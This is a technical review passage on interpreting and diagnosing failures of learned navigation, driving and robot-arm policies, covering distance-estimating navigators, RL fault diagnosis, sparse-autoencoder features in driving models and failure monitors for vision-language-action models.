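One network, trained on nearly 3,000 hours of video, looks at the current image and the goal image and estimates how many steps apart they are. A recurrent policy receives this estimate instead of the camera image, together with basic information about obstacles and its own position. The policy learned in simulation from true distances with added errors that imitated the network's mistakes. With the network's own estimates, it reached the goal in 58.7% of episodes on HM3D and 76.2% on Gibson, two collections of scanned buildings. The researchers sorted its failures into three groups:

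| Share of failures | HM3D | Gibson |
|---|---|---|
| Time-out | 71% | 62% |
| Near-match | 28% | 29% |
| Bad or uninformative goal image | 1% | 9% |

These failures are common. About 29% of all episodes on HM3D and 15% on Gibson timed out. In most time-outs, the agent kept exploring areas that looked similar to one another but were in the wrong part of the building. In a near-match, the agent stopped at a view that resembled the goal image, although the goal was usually still far away. Some near-matches were less serious because the agent could see the right object, but from the wrong place.

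Nobody has tested InFeR on this policy, but there is little reason to expect its score to rise on the robot's fifth pass through an ordinary corridor. A near-match is even less likely to trigger an alarm, because the current view closely resembles the goal. InFeR did detect infeasible image goals with GNM, where the goal looked unlike anything nearby. But even during a successful search of a large building, the robot cannot see its goal most of the time, so an alarm based on the difference between the goal and the robot's surroundings might sound almost constantly.

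The distance estimates explain many of the time-outs. The researchers gave the network pairs of viewpoints from which the goal was not visible and measured how often it picked the closer one. When both viewpoints were outside the goal's room, it was right 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. When only one was outside, it was right 65.5% of the time. In the simulator, replacing the network's estimates with true distances plus simulated errors raised the success rate to 90.2% on HM3D and 92.2% on Gibson without any change to the policy.

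That comparison resembles the one with the full-state player in Battleship, because the simulator provides distances that no camera could reveal. Some of the missing information was obtainable, however, since FGPrompt-EF, an end-to-end system that processes the goal image directly, succeeded in 71.6% and 91.1% of episodes. On a real robot the order reversed, and the VLD policy succeeded in 22 of 25 trials, compared with 15 for FGPrompt-EF.

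*VLD* suggests adding an explicit memory of visited places to reduce time-outs. The policy already receives its own position and has a recurrent memory, so it could in principle detect that it is going in circles. Probing the memory would help show whether it lacks a record of where the robot has been or the policy does not use that record. An alarm that counts returns to the same location would probably catch many time-outs, but not near-matches.

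Giving the policy the network's confidence in each estimate reduced success to 52.1% on HM3D and 68.2% on Gibson, so a measure of uncertainty doesn't necessarily help a policy that acts on it.

### Diagnosing a run from an incomplete record

An engineer investigating a failed run may have less information about it than the robot had; for example, the log might contain a position every few seconds but no images. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) formalize this problem in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, presented at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They assume that the policy works as trained but that some actions do not have their normal effect, for example because a motor is broken.

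Diagnosis uses the policy π, a simulator χ of normal conditions, and a series of observations Obs. The function consistent(Obs, π, χ) scores from 0 to 1 how likely it is that a normal run produced these observations. A diagnosis problem arises when the score is at or below a threshold T. An assumption about which components are faulty solves the problem if it fits the observations. A component can be a type of action, such as "accelerate left", or that action in one particular state. The second option gives a more precise diagnosis but takes more work.

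This definition excludes a robot that gets lost. If its motors work and the simulator is accurate, the simulated robot will wander through the same corridors as the real one, and the observations will be consistent with a normal run. An inaccurate simulator could also make a working robot look faulty, for example by modeling the floor's grip incorrectly.

Natan and colleagues distinguish several versions of the problem:

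| What varies | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Each action has one possible result | Results are partly random |
| Policy | Always takes the same action in a given state | Chooses actions at random from a distribution |
| Faults | Occur every time the robot uses the action | Come and go |
| Record of the run | Contains every state | Some states are missing |
| Record of each state | Contains every variable | Some variables are missing |

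They also distinguish between weak fault models, which describe only how the system behaves when it is healthy, and strong fault models, which also describe what each possible fault would do.

The same team had earlier built algorithms for the easiest kinds of environment, policy and fault, but with some states missing from the record. *Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2024) illustrates them with MountainCar, where a car must build up speed between two hills. In a normal run, the car accelerates right for three steps, does nothing for two, accelerates left for three and accelerates right for two. Suppose accelerating left has no effect, and the record contains only the starting state and the states after steps 5, 7 and 10.

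With the weak model, the algorithm simulates a healthy run and compares it with the record. The states match after step 5 but not after step 7. The algorithm lists steps 5, 6 and 7 as possible times of the first fault, although the paper's proof rules out step 5. The fault began at step 6, but the record is also consistent with step 7.

With the strong model, the algorithm simulates each fault on a list of candidates:

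- "Right does nothing" disagrees with the record after step 5.
- "Left accelerates right" disagrees after step 7.
- "Left does nothing" is the only candidate that remains, so the algorithm returns it.

This works only if the true fault is on the list. The algorithm stops as soon as one candidate remains, without checking it against the rest of the record. If the list contained only "right does nothing" and "left does nothing", the algorithm would stop after step 5 and return "left does nothing", even if the car's leftward acceleration was at half strength.

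The researchers tested both algorithms on MountainCar and three other small simulated tasks. They measured running time, not how precisely the diagnoses located the fault. With the strong model, running time grew in proportion to the number of candidate faults. Both algorithms ran up to 6.5 times as fast when the record contained more states, because a mismatch could appear earlier. The largest speedup usually came from recording 5% of the states instead of just the first and last. But 5% of an average MountainCar run is about nine states, so a weak-model diagnosis would still leave around 20 steps in which the fault could have begun.

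Faults that come and go are much harder to diagnose. If an action might have failed at any of 20 steps and the record contains only the start and the end, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories. To encourage work on such cases, the 2026 paper provides at least 13,000 faulty runs from seven simulated environments, three of them with random results. The faults occur with various probabilities, and researchers can hide parts of the record. The paper does not test any diagnosis method on these runs.

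The formal definition also assumes that the policy chooses its action from the current state alone. To simulate a recurrent policy, an investigator would also need its memory, and computing that requires every earlier observation. If one camera image were missing, the investigator could be unsure what a healthy robot would have done from then on, even with a perfect simulator. Recording the memory at each step, often only a few hundred numbers, would avoid this problem.

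## What internal features reveal about errors in driving models

An engineer who records a policy's internal activity during a failed drive still has to interpret it. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, tried to interpret the internal activity of two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPad. Each is a single network that receives camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a route instruction such as "turn left". It scores many possible paths for the next few seconds and chooses the highest-scoring one. Motzkus and Bernhard fitted sparse autoencoders to the activity just before the scoring stage, looked for features with an undesirable influence on the scores, and suppressed three of them.

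### From candidate paths to scores in one scene

In their most detailed example, GTRS follows another vehicle towards a place where it could turn left or go straight on, and it goes straight. The analysis has five steps:

1. GTRS starts with a fixed collection of candidate paths. For each one, it computes a vector x that combines the path with information from the images and the car's motion. The straight path and the left turn therefore have different vectors in the same scene.
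2. The autoencoder rewrites x as 256 feature strengths, zᵢ, and keeps only the 64 largest.
3. An attribution method called relevance propagation divides the score of the chosen path among the features.
4. The same method follows one feature at a time back to the camera image and produces a heat map.
5. To measure a feature's effect, the researchers replace its strength with its average over the data and recompute the scores.

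In step 3, feature i receives the relevance

Rᵢ = R · zᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼwⱼ

where R is the relevance to be divided and wᵢ is the weight that connects the feature to the score. Suppose R is 0.8 and there are two features, which contribute 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2. The first then has a relevance of 1.0 and the second −0.2, so the second counts against the path.

Features 191 and 170, two of the four most important in the scene, respond to the vehicle ahead. GTRS receives images from two moments side by side, and each of these features highlights the vehicle in one of them. Feature 38 responds to a vehicle ahead on similar road layouts. Feature 162 responds to yellow markings at left turns, and it is strongly active but has negative relevance for the straight path. A feature's strength therefore shows that the network has detected something, but not how the feature affects the choice of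 path.

The heat maps are the least reliable part of the analysis. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that GTRS's image-processing layers tend to produce high values in the centre of the image, which can hide the real source of a feature. A feature that tracks the weather or the car's speed has no particular location to highlight. Step 5 gives better evidence because it is an intervention.

### The car ahead and the traffic light

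GTRS has separate outputs for collisions, lane keeping, traffic lights and other aspects of driving, so step 5 can measure a feature's effect on each of them. For output f_h, the effect of feature i is the average of

| f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ replaced by its mean) |

A group of features that respond to a vehicle ahead influenced every output. Most of these effects make sense, since the vehicle limits how far the car can go and shows where it is safe to drive. For paths that would probably hit the vehicle, the features had a much stronger influence on the collision outputs, as they should. But one of these features, feature 58, also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, where a close vehicle ahead often means the car is approaching an intersection.

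Such a shortcut could cause a failure when the correlation doesn't hold, for instance when the car is first in line at a red light. Suppose the car must stop for a red light in 2% of scenes, and another vehicle is waiting ahead in 95% of those scenes. A model that detected red lights only from the vehicle ahead would fail in at most 0.1% of all scenes, so its average traffic-light score would be at least 0.999. GTRS with the autoencoder inserted scored 0.9987. An average this high therefore doesn't rule out heavy reliance on the shortcut.

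Motzkus and Bernhard do not show a failure of this kind. They measured each feature's effects on the ten images that activated it most, but the dangerous scenes would be those with no vehicle ahead. The label "car ahead" is also uncertain, because it comes from inspecting images and heat maps. If feature 58 responds to queues at intersections instead, its effect on the traffic-light score is much less surprising.

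A feature that responds only to vehicles can still legitimately inform the agent's decisions when part of the scene is hidden. If a truck hides the traffic light, a vehicle stopped at the intersection is good evidence that the light is red. The feature's influence is an error only if it outweighs a light the camera can see. One could test this by editing images to change the light and the vehicle separately, then checking which edit changes the chosen path.

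### Where the diagnosis comes from

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) develops the idea that a driving policy can mistake a correlate for a cause. In its main example, a policy learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the indicator is on. This predicts the recorded actions very well, but on the road the indicator comes on only after the policy has braked, so the policy doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A policy that cannot see the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information.

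Imitation learning fits p(A | X), the probability of the expert's action A given the observation X. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy needs p(A | do(X)), the probability of the action if someone set X by hand. For example, switching on the brake indicator by hand would not make an expert brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can get p(A | do(X)) right only by learning which parts of X cause the expert's action.

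"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" demonstrates the problem by adding the player's previous action to the screen in video games. In Pong, the policy then predicted expert actions outside its training data more accurately, but scored worse when it played. The paper also cites a driving experiment where a model with access to the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without. When driving, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions as the other model, although collision counts varied widely.

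To fix this, they trained one network that could work with any subset of the observed quantities hidden, then chose the best subset by running the resulting policies or by asking the expert what to do where the policies disagreed. Later work found other forms of the problem. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), for example, the policies repeat their previous action. *CausalVAD* (2026) tries to remove misleading correlations from end-to-end driving models by adding a causal correction to training. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), the less resource-intensive fixes have each addressed one form of the problem, and nobody has shown that any of them transfers to another.

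The suspected shortcut in GTRS would fail less often than reliance on the brake indicator. The indicator stops being useful as soon as the policy takes control, so a road test would expose the error quickly. Other vehicles keep stopping at red lights whoever is driving, so a shortcut based on them would work until the car met an unusual scene. That makes it a more plausible cause of rare failures and harder to find by testing.

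### A rear camera with no effect

When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera image from the input to the driving model iPad, the activity of its features did not change. They also found no measurable gradient from the model's output to that camera, so small changes in the rear image had no detectable effect on the scores.

Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the model did not learn to use the rear view because its training data, recorded real drives from the NAVSIM benchmark, did not require it. They suggest that other models trained on NAVSIM may behave the same way. The design of the model, described in *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), offers another explanation. The model refines 64 candidate paths over several rounds. In each round, it places the car at points along every path, projects the car's corners into the camera images, and reads image features only around those positions.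 It skips any view that contains none of these positions. A path that leads forward should rarely have a point in the rear view, so the network may have no way to use that image.

These explanations call for different remedies. More recordings of dangers behind the car would help if the problem is the data, but not if the model cannot read the rear image. One could tell the explanations apart by giving the model a reversing path and checking whether the rear camera then affects its score.

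NAVSIM data may not always lead to this result. In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) trained a related model, DrivoR, that compresses each camera image into 16 vectors. For the rear camera, most of the vectors became nearly identical and only one remained distinct. But when DrivoR scored its candidate paths, it sometimes attended to the left or rear camera, depending on how sharply the path turned and whether there was a risk of collision. The rear view was therefore available to the part of the model that chose the path, though attention doesn't prove that the image changed the decision.

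A model that does not use its rear camera could fail when it changes lanes in front of a fast vehicle approaching from behind. The camera would have recorded the vehicle, so the cause would be that the model did not represent it. Motzkus and Bernhard do not show such a collision. NAVSIM is unlikely to reveal many of them, because it checks only a few seconds of driving and counts only collisions for which the model's car is at fault.

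Still, the rear-camera finding gives a more definite prediction than the traffic-light finding. If the rear image has no effect on iPad, the model must choose the same path whether or not the rear camera shows an approaching vehicle, as long as no other camera can see it. A tester could therefore look for failures in scenes where only the rear camera shows the danger.

### Suppressing three features

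Motzkus and Bernhard suppressed feature 177 because it negatively influenced several of GTRS's outputs, and features 59 and 71 because they correlated closely with 177 and also affected several outputs. They did not report suppressing feature 58. They set the three features to zero in every scene and reran the model to get new paths. NAVSIM then scored those paths, so the results do not depend on the model's own estimates.

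| NAVSIM score | With autoencoder | Three features suppressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving in the correct direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | +0.0002 |
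| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the gain over the unmodified model is 0.069, or about 13%. Motzkus and Bernhard give only the overall score for the unmodified model, so some of the improvements in the table may only undo damage caused by the autoencoder.

The car became more cautious, and NAVSIM's scoring rewards caution. In the benchmark's original version, the score is

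NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Losing 0.1 of progress costs a faultless path only about 0.04, while leaving the drivable area reduces the whole score to zero. A model that often leaves the road can therefore gain a lot by choosing shorter, safer paths. Motzkus and Bernhard report that the modified model did replace risky paths with more moderate ones.

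Such a change does not require knowledge of internal features. Kirby and colleagues made DrivoR safer and more comfortable, but reduced its progress, by adjusting the weights on its separate scores. A useful control would adjust GTRS's score weights until its progress also fell to 0.54. If its other scores improved just as much, the three features would have no special importance.

Another control would be to suppress three features at random. GTRS seems sensitive to small changes in its internal activity, because inserting autoencoders of different sizes, without suppressing any features, gave overall scores between 0.418 and 0.552. The autoencoders were all of the same basic type and reproduced at least 96% of the variance. The highest score beat the unmodified model's.

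Motzkus and Bernhard do not say what the three features represent, or whether they used different scenes to choose the features and to evaluate the change. If they used the same scenes, part of the gain may be due to chance. This would be difficult to check independently, because Tao, Liu and colleagues could not find public code for the study as of November 17, 2026 (*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, 2026).

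The failures that became less common were also not rare before the change, when GTRS lost about a quarter of the available score for staying on the drivable area. Traffic-light failures were already rare, and the score for them hardly changed.

These results are limited evidence about driving because neither version of the benchmark lets the model drive continuously and respond to the consequences of its own decisions. The original NAVSIM simulates a chosen path for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The newer version adds a second stage with artificial camera views from shifted positions, which, as *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains, tests whether a model can recover after drifting off course. DrivoR scored about 93 out of 100 on the original benchmark but completed only 49.8% of its routes on average in HUGSIM, a simulator that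 does allow continuous driving. The HUGSIM scenes were different and many were harder, so the lack of continuous driving in NAVSIM is probably not the only reason for the gap.

### Features in a single-camera model

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues at Purdue University, 2026) studies a simpler model. The model receives one image from a front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds, predicts how far each will be from the path the human driver took, and chooses the one with the smallest predicted error. The researchers trained it on 250,000 samples from a Waymo data set that focuses on unusual situations, such as construction sites.

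They then trained an autoencoder with 384 features, of which at most 24 are active at a time. Features that were often active together formed four groups, and these groups alone identified the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. The model receives the instruction as an input, which makes this accuracy less impressive. The instruction, the car's past motion and the interaction between them accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image accounted for 14% directly and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

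Gagvani and colleagues also ran an image-editing test, which is missing for GTRS. They used an image-editing model to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, while keeping the other inputs fixed. In one example, changing the light made the driving model stop instead of driving on, and a few of its features changed strongly. This shows that the driving model can respond to the light itself, at least in that scene.

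The researchers then tested whether the features that responded to such edits also controlled braking. They strengthened the features one at a time and measured how much the planned braking changed. The direction of the change matched the feature's response to the edit in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was only 0.172, so a feature's response to an edit explained about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. The feature with the most reliable effect on braking belonged to a group that was most active during fast, straight driving. The images that activate a feature are therefore a weak guide to what the feature will do.

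The features also helped correct the model's choice of path. A small additional network, called an adapter, received the features, a candidate path and its original score, and predicted how wrong the score was. The corrected scores reduced the average error of the chosen path by 3.44% and improved its average rank from 16.7 to 15.6 out of 50, where 1 is the path closest to the human driver's.

Unlike Motzkus and Bernhard, Gagvani and colleagues compared their correction with similar ones that did not use the autoencoder's features. An adapter that received the model's original activity reduced the error by 2.74%, and one with a new encoder of the same size, trained only for this task, reduced it by 2.86%. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding an adapter. The original average error was 1.40 metres, and the full correction reduced it by about 5 centimetres, of which the autoencoder's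 features contributed about 1 centimetre.

Like average success rates, these figures give little information about rare failures. A chosen path that is wrong by 20 metres in one of 10,000 scenes adds only 2 millimetres to the average error. In one example, the adapter made the model wait at a red light instead of accelerating into the intersection, but the researchers do not report how often it prevented or caused such errors.

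A smaller average error may not mean better driving. In tests with the CARLA driving simulator, Guo, Wu and colleagues found that iPad's paths were further from the expert's than those of an earlier model, UniAD, with average errors of 0.97 and 0.73 metres. Yet iPad completed 35.9% of its routes successfully, compared with 16.4% for UniAD. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this mismatch as typical of causal confusion, where a policy predicts recorded actions well but performs poorly once it is in control. The Purdue tests all used recordings, so they did not measure how well a policy drives when it is in control.

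### Looking for errors in individual scenes

Researchers can measure what a model relies on in each scene instead of averaging over a benchmark. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that keeps a separate internal vector for each object it detects. The study removed the objects one at a time and measured how much the planned path changed. A separate rule classified each object by whether it could physically affect the car, based on its position, speed and type.

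In 81 recorded frames, relevant objects influenced the path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path about as much as an average relevant object. This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it compares the largest of many values in each frame with an average. Even so, in some frames the model relied strongly on an object classified as irrelevant under the rule.

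The rule may also mislabel useful information as irrelevant. A bus stopped in the next lane may be too far to the side to hit the car, but it could hide a pedestrian, so slowing down for it may be correct. Real recordings contain no labels to settle such cases.

Tao, Liu and colleagues started from two scenes in which a model called SimWAM planned a path that led to an at-fault collision with a truck in simulation. Their method groups related features into blocks. In the first scene, they strengthened part of a block that responds to the rear of cars, and the car slowed down. In the second, they removed a block that responds to roads and roadsides, and the car slowed down and changed its path. Each change prevented the collision in three runs with different random noise.

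This comes closer to explaining a particular failure than a better average score does, but the evidence is limited. Both scenes came from the data used to fit the features, the researchers found the changes through an exploratory search, and they tested a single four-second plan in each run. The changes were about 10 and 2.5 times as large as the original activity, and a disturbance of that size might slow the car in almost any scene. To show that a weak response to the truck caused the first collision, the researchers would need to find that the block was less active than usual as the car approached and that restoring its normal activity prevented the crash.

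## Robot arms and language-model navigators: failures read from inside

In the driving studies, researchers mostly named features by looking at the images that activated them, and they tested few of the names on new scenes. Researchers working on robot arms have recently been stricter about both naming and testing. The arms run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the black bowl on the plate" and produce movements of the arm and gripper.

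These models' internal activity contains signs of failure. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that reads a VLA's final layer and produces a single failure score. The network learns from both failed and successful runs, whereas InFeR treats unfamiliar images as a warning, because a robot that attempts many tasks will often meet unfamiliar images it can handle. In simulation, the network scored a failed run above a successful one in about 81% of pairs on tasks used in training and 78% on new tasks. Failures on different tasks therefore seem to leave similar traces, so the score cannot distinguish a dropped pot from a missed grasp.

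In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) try to detect and explain failures using the same internal features. If a gripper closes just short of a bowl, someone watching cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or began to close the gripper too early. With their method, MIND, they look for features that would distinguish these cases.

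### Naming features by a fixed rule

A VLA processes each moment as a list of tokens, each standing for an image patch, a word of the instruction or part of the coming action. MIND fits a sparse autoencoder to the activity at each token separately. For OpenVLA, one of three policies in the study, the autoencoder has 16,384 features, and 40 to 50 of them are typically active at one token.

Before looking at any feature, the researchers fixed a list of concepts. State concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator records when each one is true. The naming rule then works as follows:

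1. Count a feature as firing when its strength exceeds a set fraction of its maximum. The rule tries 0, 10, 20 and 30%.
2. For each concept, calculate the precision (the share of firings at which the concept is true) and the recall (the share of the concept's occurrences at which the feature fires).
3. Keep the concepts with a precision of at least 0.9, a recall of at least 0.05 and at least 50 firings. Name the feature after the one with the highest recall.
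4. Repeat the test on episodes that played no part in choosing the name. The firings must come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one.

Suppose a feature fires 200 times, and the gripper is about to close in 188 of those cases. The feature's precision is 94%, which justifies labeling it "gripper about to close". If the gripper is about to close 2,000 times in all, the feature's recall is 9.4%. It fails to fire in about 90% of the cases where the gripper is about to close, so when it doesn't fire, that is weak evidence that the policy does not represent the closure. Using several features per concept reduces this problem.

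The simulator labels the gripper's actual position, not the position the policy represents. A feature that tracked the policy's own estimate of whether the bowl was near would therefore fail the precision requirement if that estimate were often wrong. The rule can find such a feature only when mistakes are uncommon, as they are when failures are rare.

On OpenVLA, some feature names held both for new starting positions and for a task that MIND had never used. By the same rule, no names held for single neurons, random directions or an untrained copy of the policy. Two autoencoders with different random starts shared 81 to 83% of their named features. Barez and colleagues report a much lower overlap, less than half, for features in general, but named features are presumably among the clearest.

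### Does the policy act through these features?

Ahmed and colleagues tested this by clamping, which means holding a feature at a fixed high value while the robot runs. They used 1.5 times the feature's normal maximum. If a feature named "move up" helps move the arm, clamping it should make the arm rise.

Features for 14 motion concepts were clamped in OpenVLA, with the same direction counted separately in different groups of tasks. For 12 of the concepts, clamping one feature raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features or random directions never raised it by more than 8 percentage points. The other two concepts were both downward movements. Clamping a single feature had a weaker effect on these, but clamping all the features with that name together raised the share to 100%.

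This is good evidence that OpenVLA's movements depend on these features. However, the 14 concepts were arm movements and a turn, not closing the gripper, so there is no comparable evidence for the features in the bowl example.

In π0.5, another VLA, clamping moved the arm along the correct axis but in the wrong direction. When the researchers clamped a feature named for movement in the +x direction, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when they clamped random features. Probes trained on labelled data also pointed the wrong way, so the naming rule did not cause the reversal. Some features labelled −x did push the arm towards +x, but they were too imprecise to be named.

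Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. That seems right for the axis, but anyone hoping to prevent a failure by suppressing a named feature would first have to test whether suppression helps or makes things worse.

### A gripper that closes too early

For every named feature, MIND records whether it is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on or off recently. A linear model combines these numbers z into an alarm score s = w·z + w₀. If z̄ is the average of the numbers over successful episodes and s̄ the corresponding score, then

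s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Each term is the contribution of one number, and adding the terms for all features with the same name gives that concept's contribution. Here is an invented example for the bowl, using only the share of the last 16 frames in which each concept's feature was active:

| Concept | Usual share | Share now | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
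| Bowl grasped | 0.4 | 0 | −3 | 1.2 |
| Gripper near bowl | 0.3 | 0 | −2 | 0.6 |

The score is 3.4 above normal, and the decision to close the gripper contributes the most. The policy was about to close the gripper while the "near bowl" feature was inactive, so MIND would report an early decision to close, a case of misused information. If that feature had been active while the gripper was still short of the bowl, the better explanation would have been a misjudged position, a case of unrepresented information.

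The usual share is an average over whole successful episodes, so "bowl grasped" contributes to the alarm's score even at the start of a normal episode, before any robot could have grasped the bowl. The contributions explain that score and may not identify what caused the policy to fail.

In one real OpenVLA failure, the alarm came at step 66, 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl had ever become active. The largest contribution, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but were inactive here, which doesn't suggest any particular cause. By the time of the alarm, some of the unusual activity may have been a result of the failure.

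A direct test would be to suppress the closing feature until the "near bowl" feature became active, then see whether the robot picked up the bowl. Ahmed and colleagues did not try this because they used clamping only to check what features do.

### Good detection, poor diagnosis

The study measures detection with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed episode has a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every failure above every success gives 1. The table compares MIND with a monitor that reads all of the policy's activity. The share of successful episodes with a false alarm is in parentheses.

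| Policy and task | Named features | All activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
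| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

On π0.5 in simulation, the test contained 77 failures and 88 successes, which make 6,776 failure-success pairs. An AUROC of 0.991 means about 61 pairs are ranked in the wrong order, and 0.988 means about 81, so the two monitors are effectively tied. The difference between false-alarm rates of 6% and 3% is only two or three episodes. Restricting the monitor to readable, named features therefore worked about as well as using the full activity.

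A high AUROC is also easier to achieve than it seems, because failed OpenVLA episodes run until the time limit and elapsed time alone could separate most of them from successes. MIND's main advantage is speed, as it typically raised the alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, whereas a rule based on episode length took 49 to 158. On the real robot, an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left little evidence of failure. The main monitors' results there could be due to chance.

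The failures also weren't rare, because the researchers moved and rotated objects until π0.5 failed in 30% of attempts. If it failed once in 1,000 attempts and the rates of detection and false alarms stayed the same, only about 3% of alarms would correspond to actual failures.

A language model diagnoses a failure by turning the record of named features into a short note. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of the language model's answers matched the record, so the note describes it fairly accurately. But the note gave the right failure type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A simple rule applied to the same record was right for 16, so better-written notes would probably not have helped.

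An alarm needs only some difference between failed and successful episodes. The "bowl grasped" features may stay inactive whether the gripper misses the bowl or knocks it away, and either case justifies an alarm. A diagnosis needs features that differ between these two failures, but the researchers found that their list of concepts did not cover the stages that distinguish the failure types. On the real robot, features for holding a lid also fired briefly in attempts where the hand never grasped it, which led to confusion in the notes between "never grasped the lid" and "failed to place the lid".

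These scores cover only the visible type of failure. The simulator can show that a grasp failed, but not whether the policy chose to close the gripper too early, so even 48 correct answers would not have confirmed that kind of explanation.

### Are the features general or memorized?

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) reported a less hopeful result in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They classified most features as memorized rather than general. A memorized feature responds to a particular episode or scene, while a general one responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many episodes. The share of features they classified as memorized was 98.4% in one layer of a π0.5 model fine-tuned on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and 99.6% for OpenVLA. It averaged 89% for a π0.5 model fine-tuned on DROID, a larger and more varied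 collection of robot recordings.

Some general features had clear effects. When the researchers strengthened one that normally activates just before a grasp, the robot hovered above the object without picking it up. When they strengthened one for carrying, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. But many features that seemed to have a clear meaning had weak or unpredictable effects.

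Ahmed and colleagues argue that Swann and colleagues' method produced the high share of memorized features. Swann and colleagues averaged the activity of all tokens at each time step before fitting the autoencoder, which can mix the image, the instruction and the coming action. On the project page, they defend this choice by arguing that the time step is the natural unit for robot data. People also named the features by inspection, without the fixed retest that MIND uses.

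The way Swann and colleagues classify features matters too. They labelled 30 features by hand for each data set and fitted a formula to the labels. For LIBERO, the estimated probability that a feature is general is

P = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

where σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, o is how many times the feature switches on per episode in which it appears, c is the share of episodes in which it appears, a is its average peak strength and r is the share of the episode for which it typically stays on. Consider a feature that switches on exactly once in every episode, perhaps when the task is complete, with a = 0.5 and r = 0.1. Its P is 0.43, so it counts as memorized, although it appears everywhere. With the formula for DROID, the same feature has a P of 0.80 and counts as general. Some of the difference between the two data sets may therefore come from the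 formulas.

However, MIND does not show that most features are general. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary (less than 0.4%) had names that held for new starting positions. Swann and colleagues classified 42 of 9,389 OpenVLA features (about 0.4%) as general. The measures differ because MIND counts only features that match its list of concepts, but both results are compatible with a small set of general features among many that are narrow or hard to name. Applying both tests to both kinds of autoencoder would show how much the two studies disagree.

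Other work gives some reason to expect features tied to particular scenes. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang) reports from more than 25,000 episodes that vision dominates language in VLAs. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) keeps the memorized category but splits general features into those that describe the present and those that predict future states or actions.

The memorized features may be the important ones for explaining failures. If a policy fails because it repeats a movement from one training recording, a monitor that reads only named features may detect the result but miss the cause. Swann and colleagues suggest an alarm that goes off when a policy relies on memorized features, but haven't built one.

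### Explaining a navigator without access to its network

Many agents that follow spoken or written directions use commercial language models whose internal activity outsiders cannot read. *DEFT* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) treats three such navigators as black boxes. Each receives a route instruction and moves between connected viewpoints in scans of real buildings. In one failure, the navigator NavGPT detected a staircase at step 5 but went down instead of up, and it never recovered.

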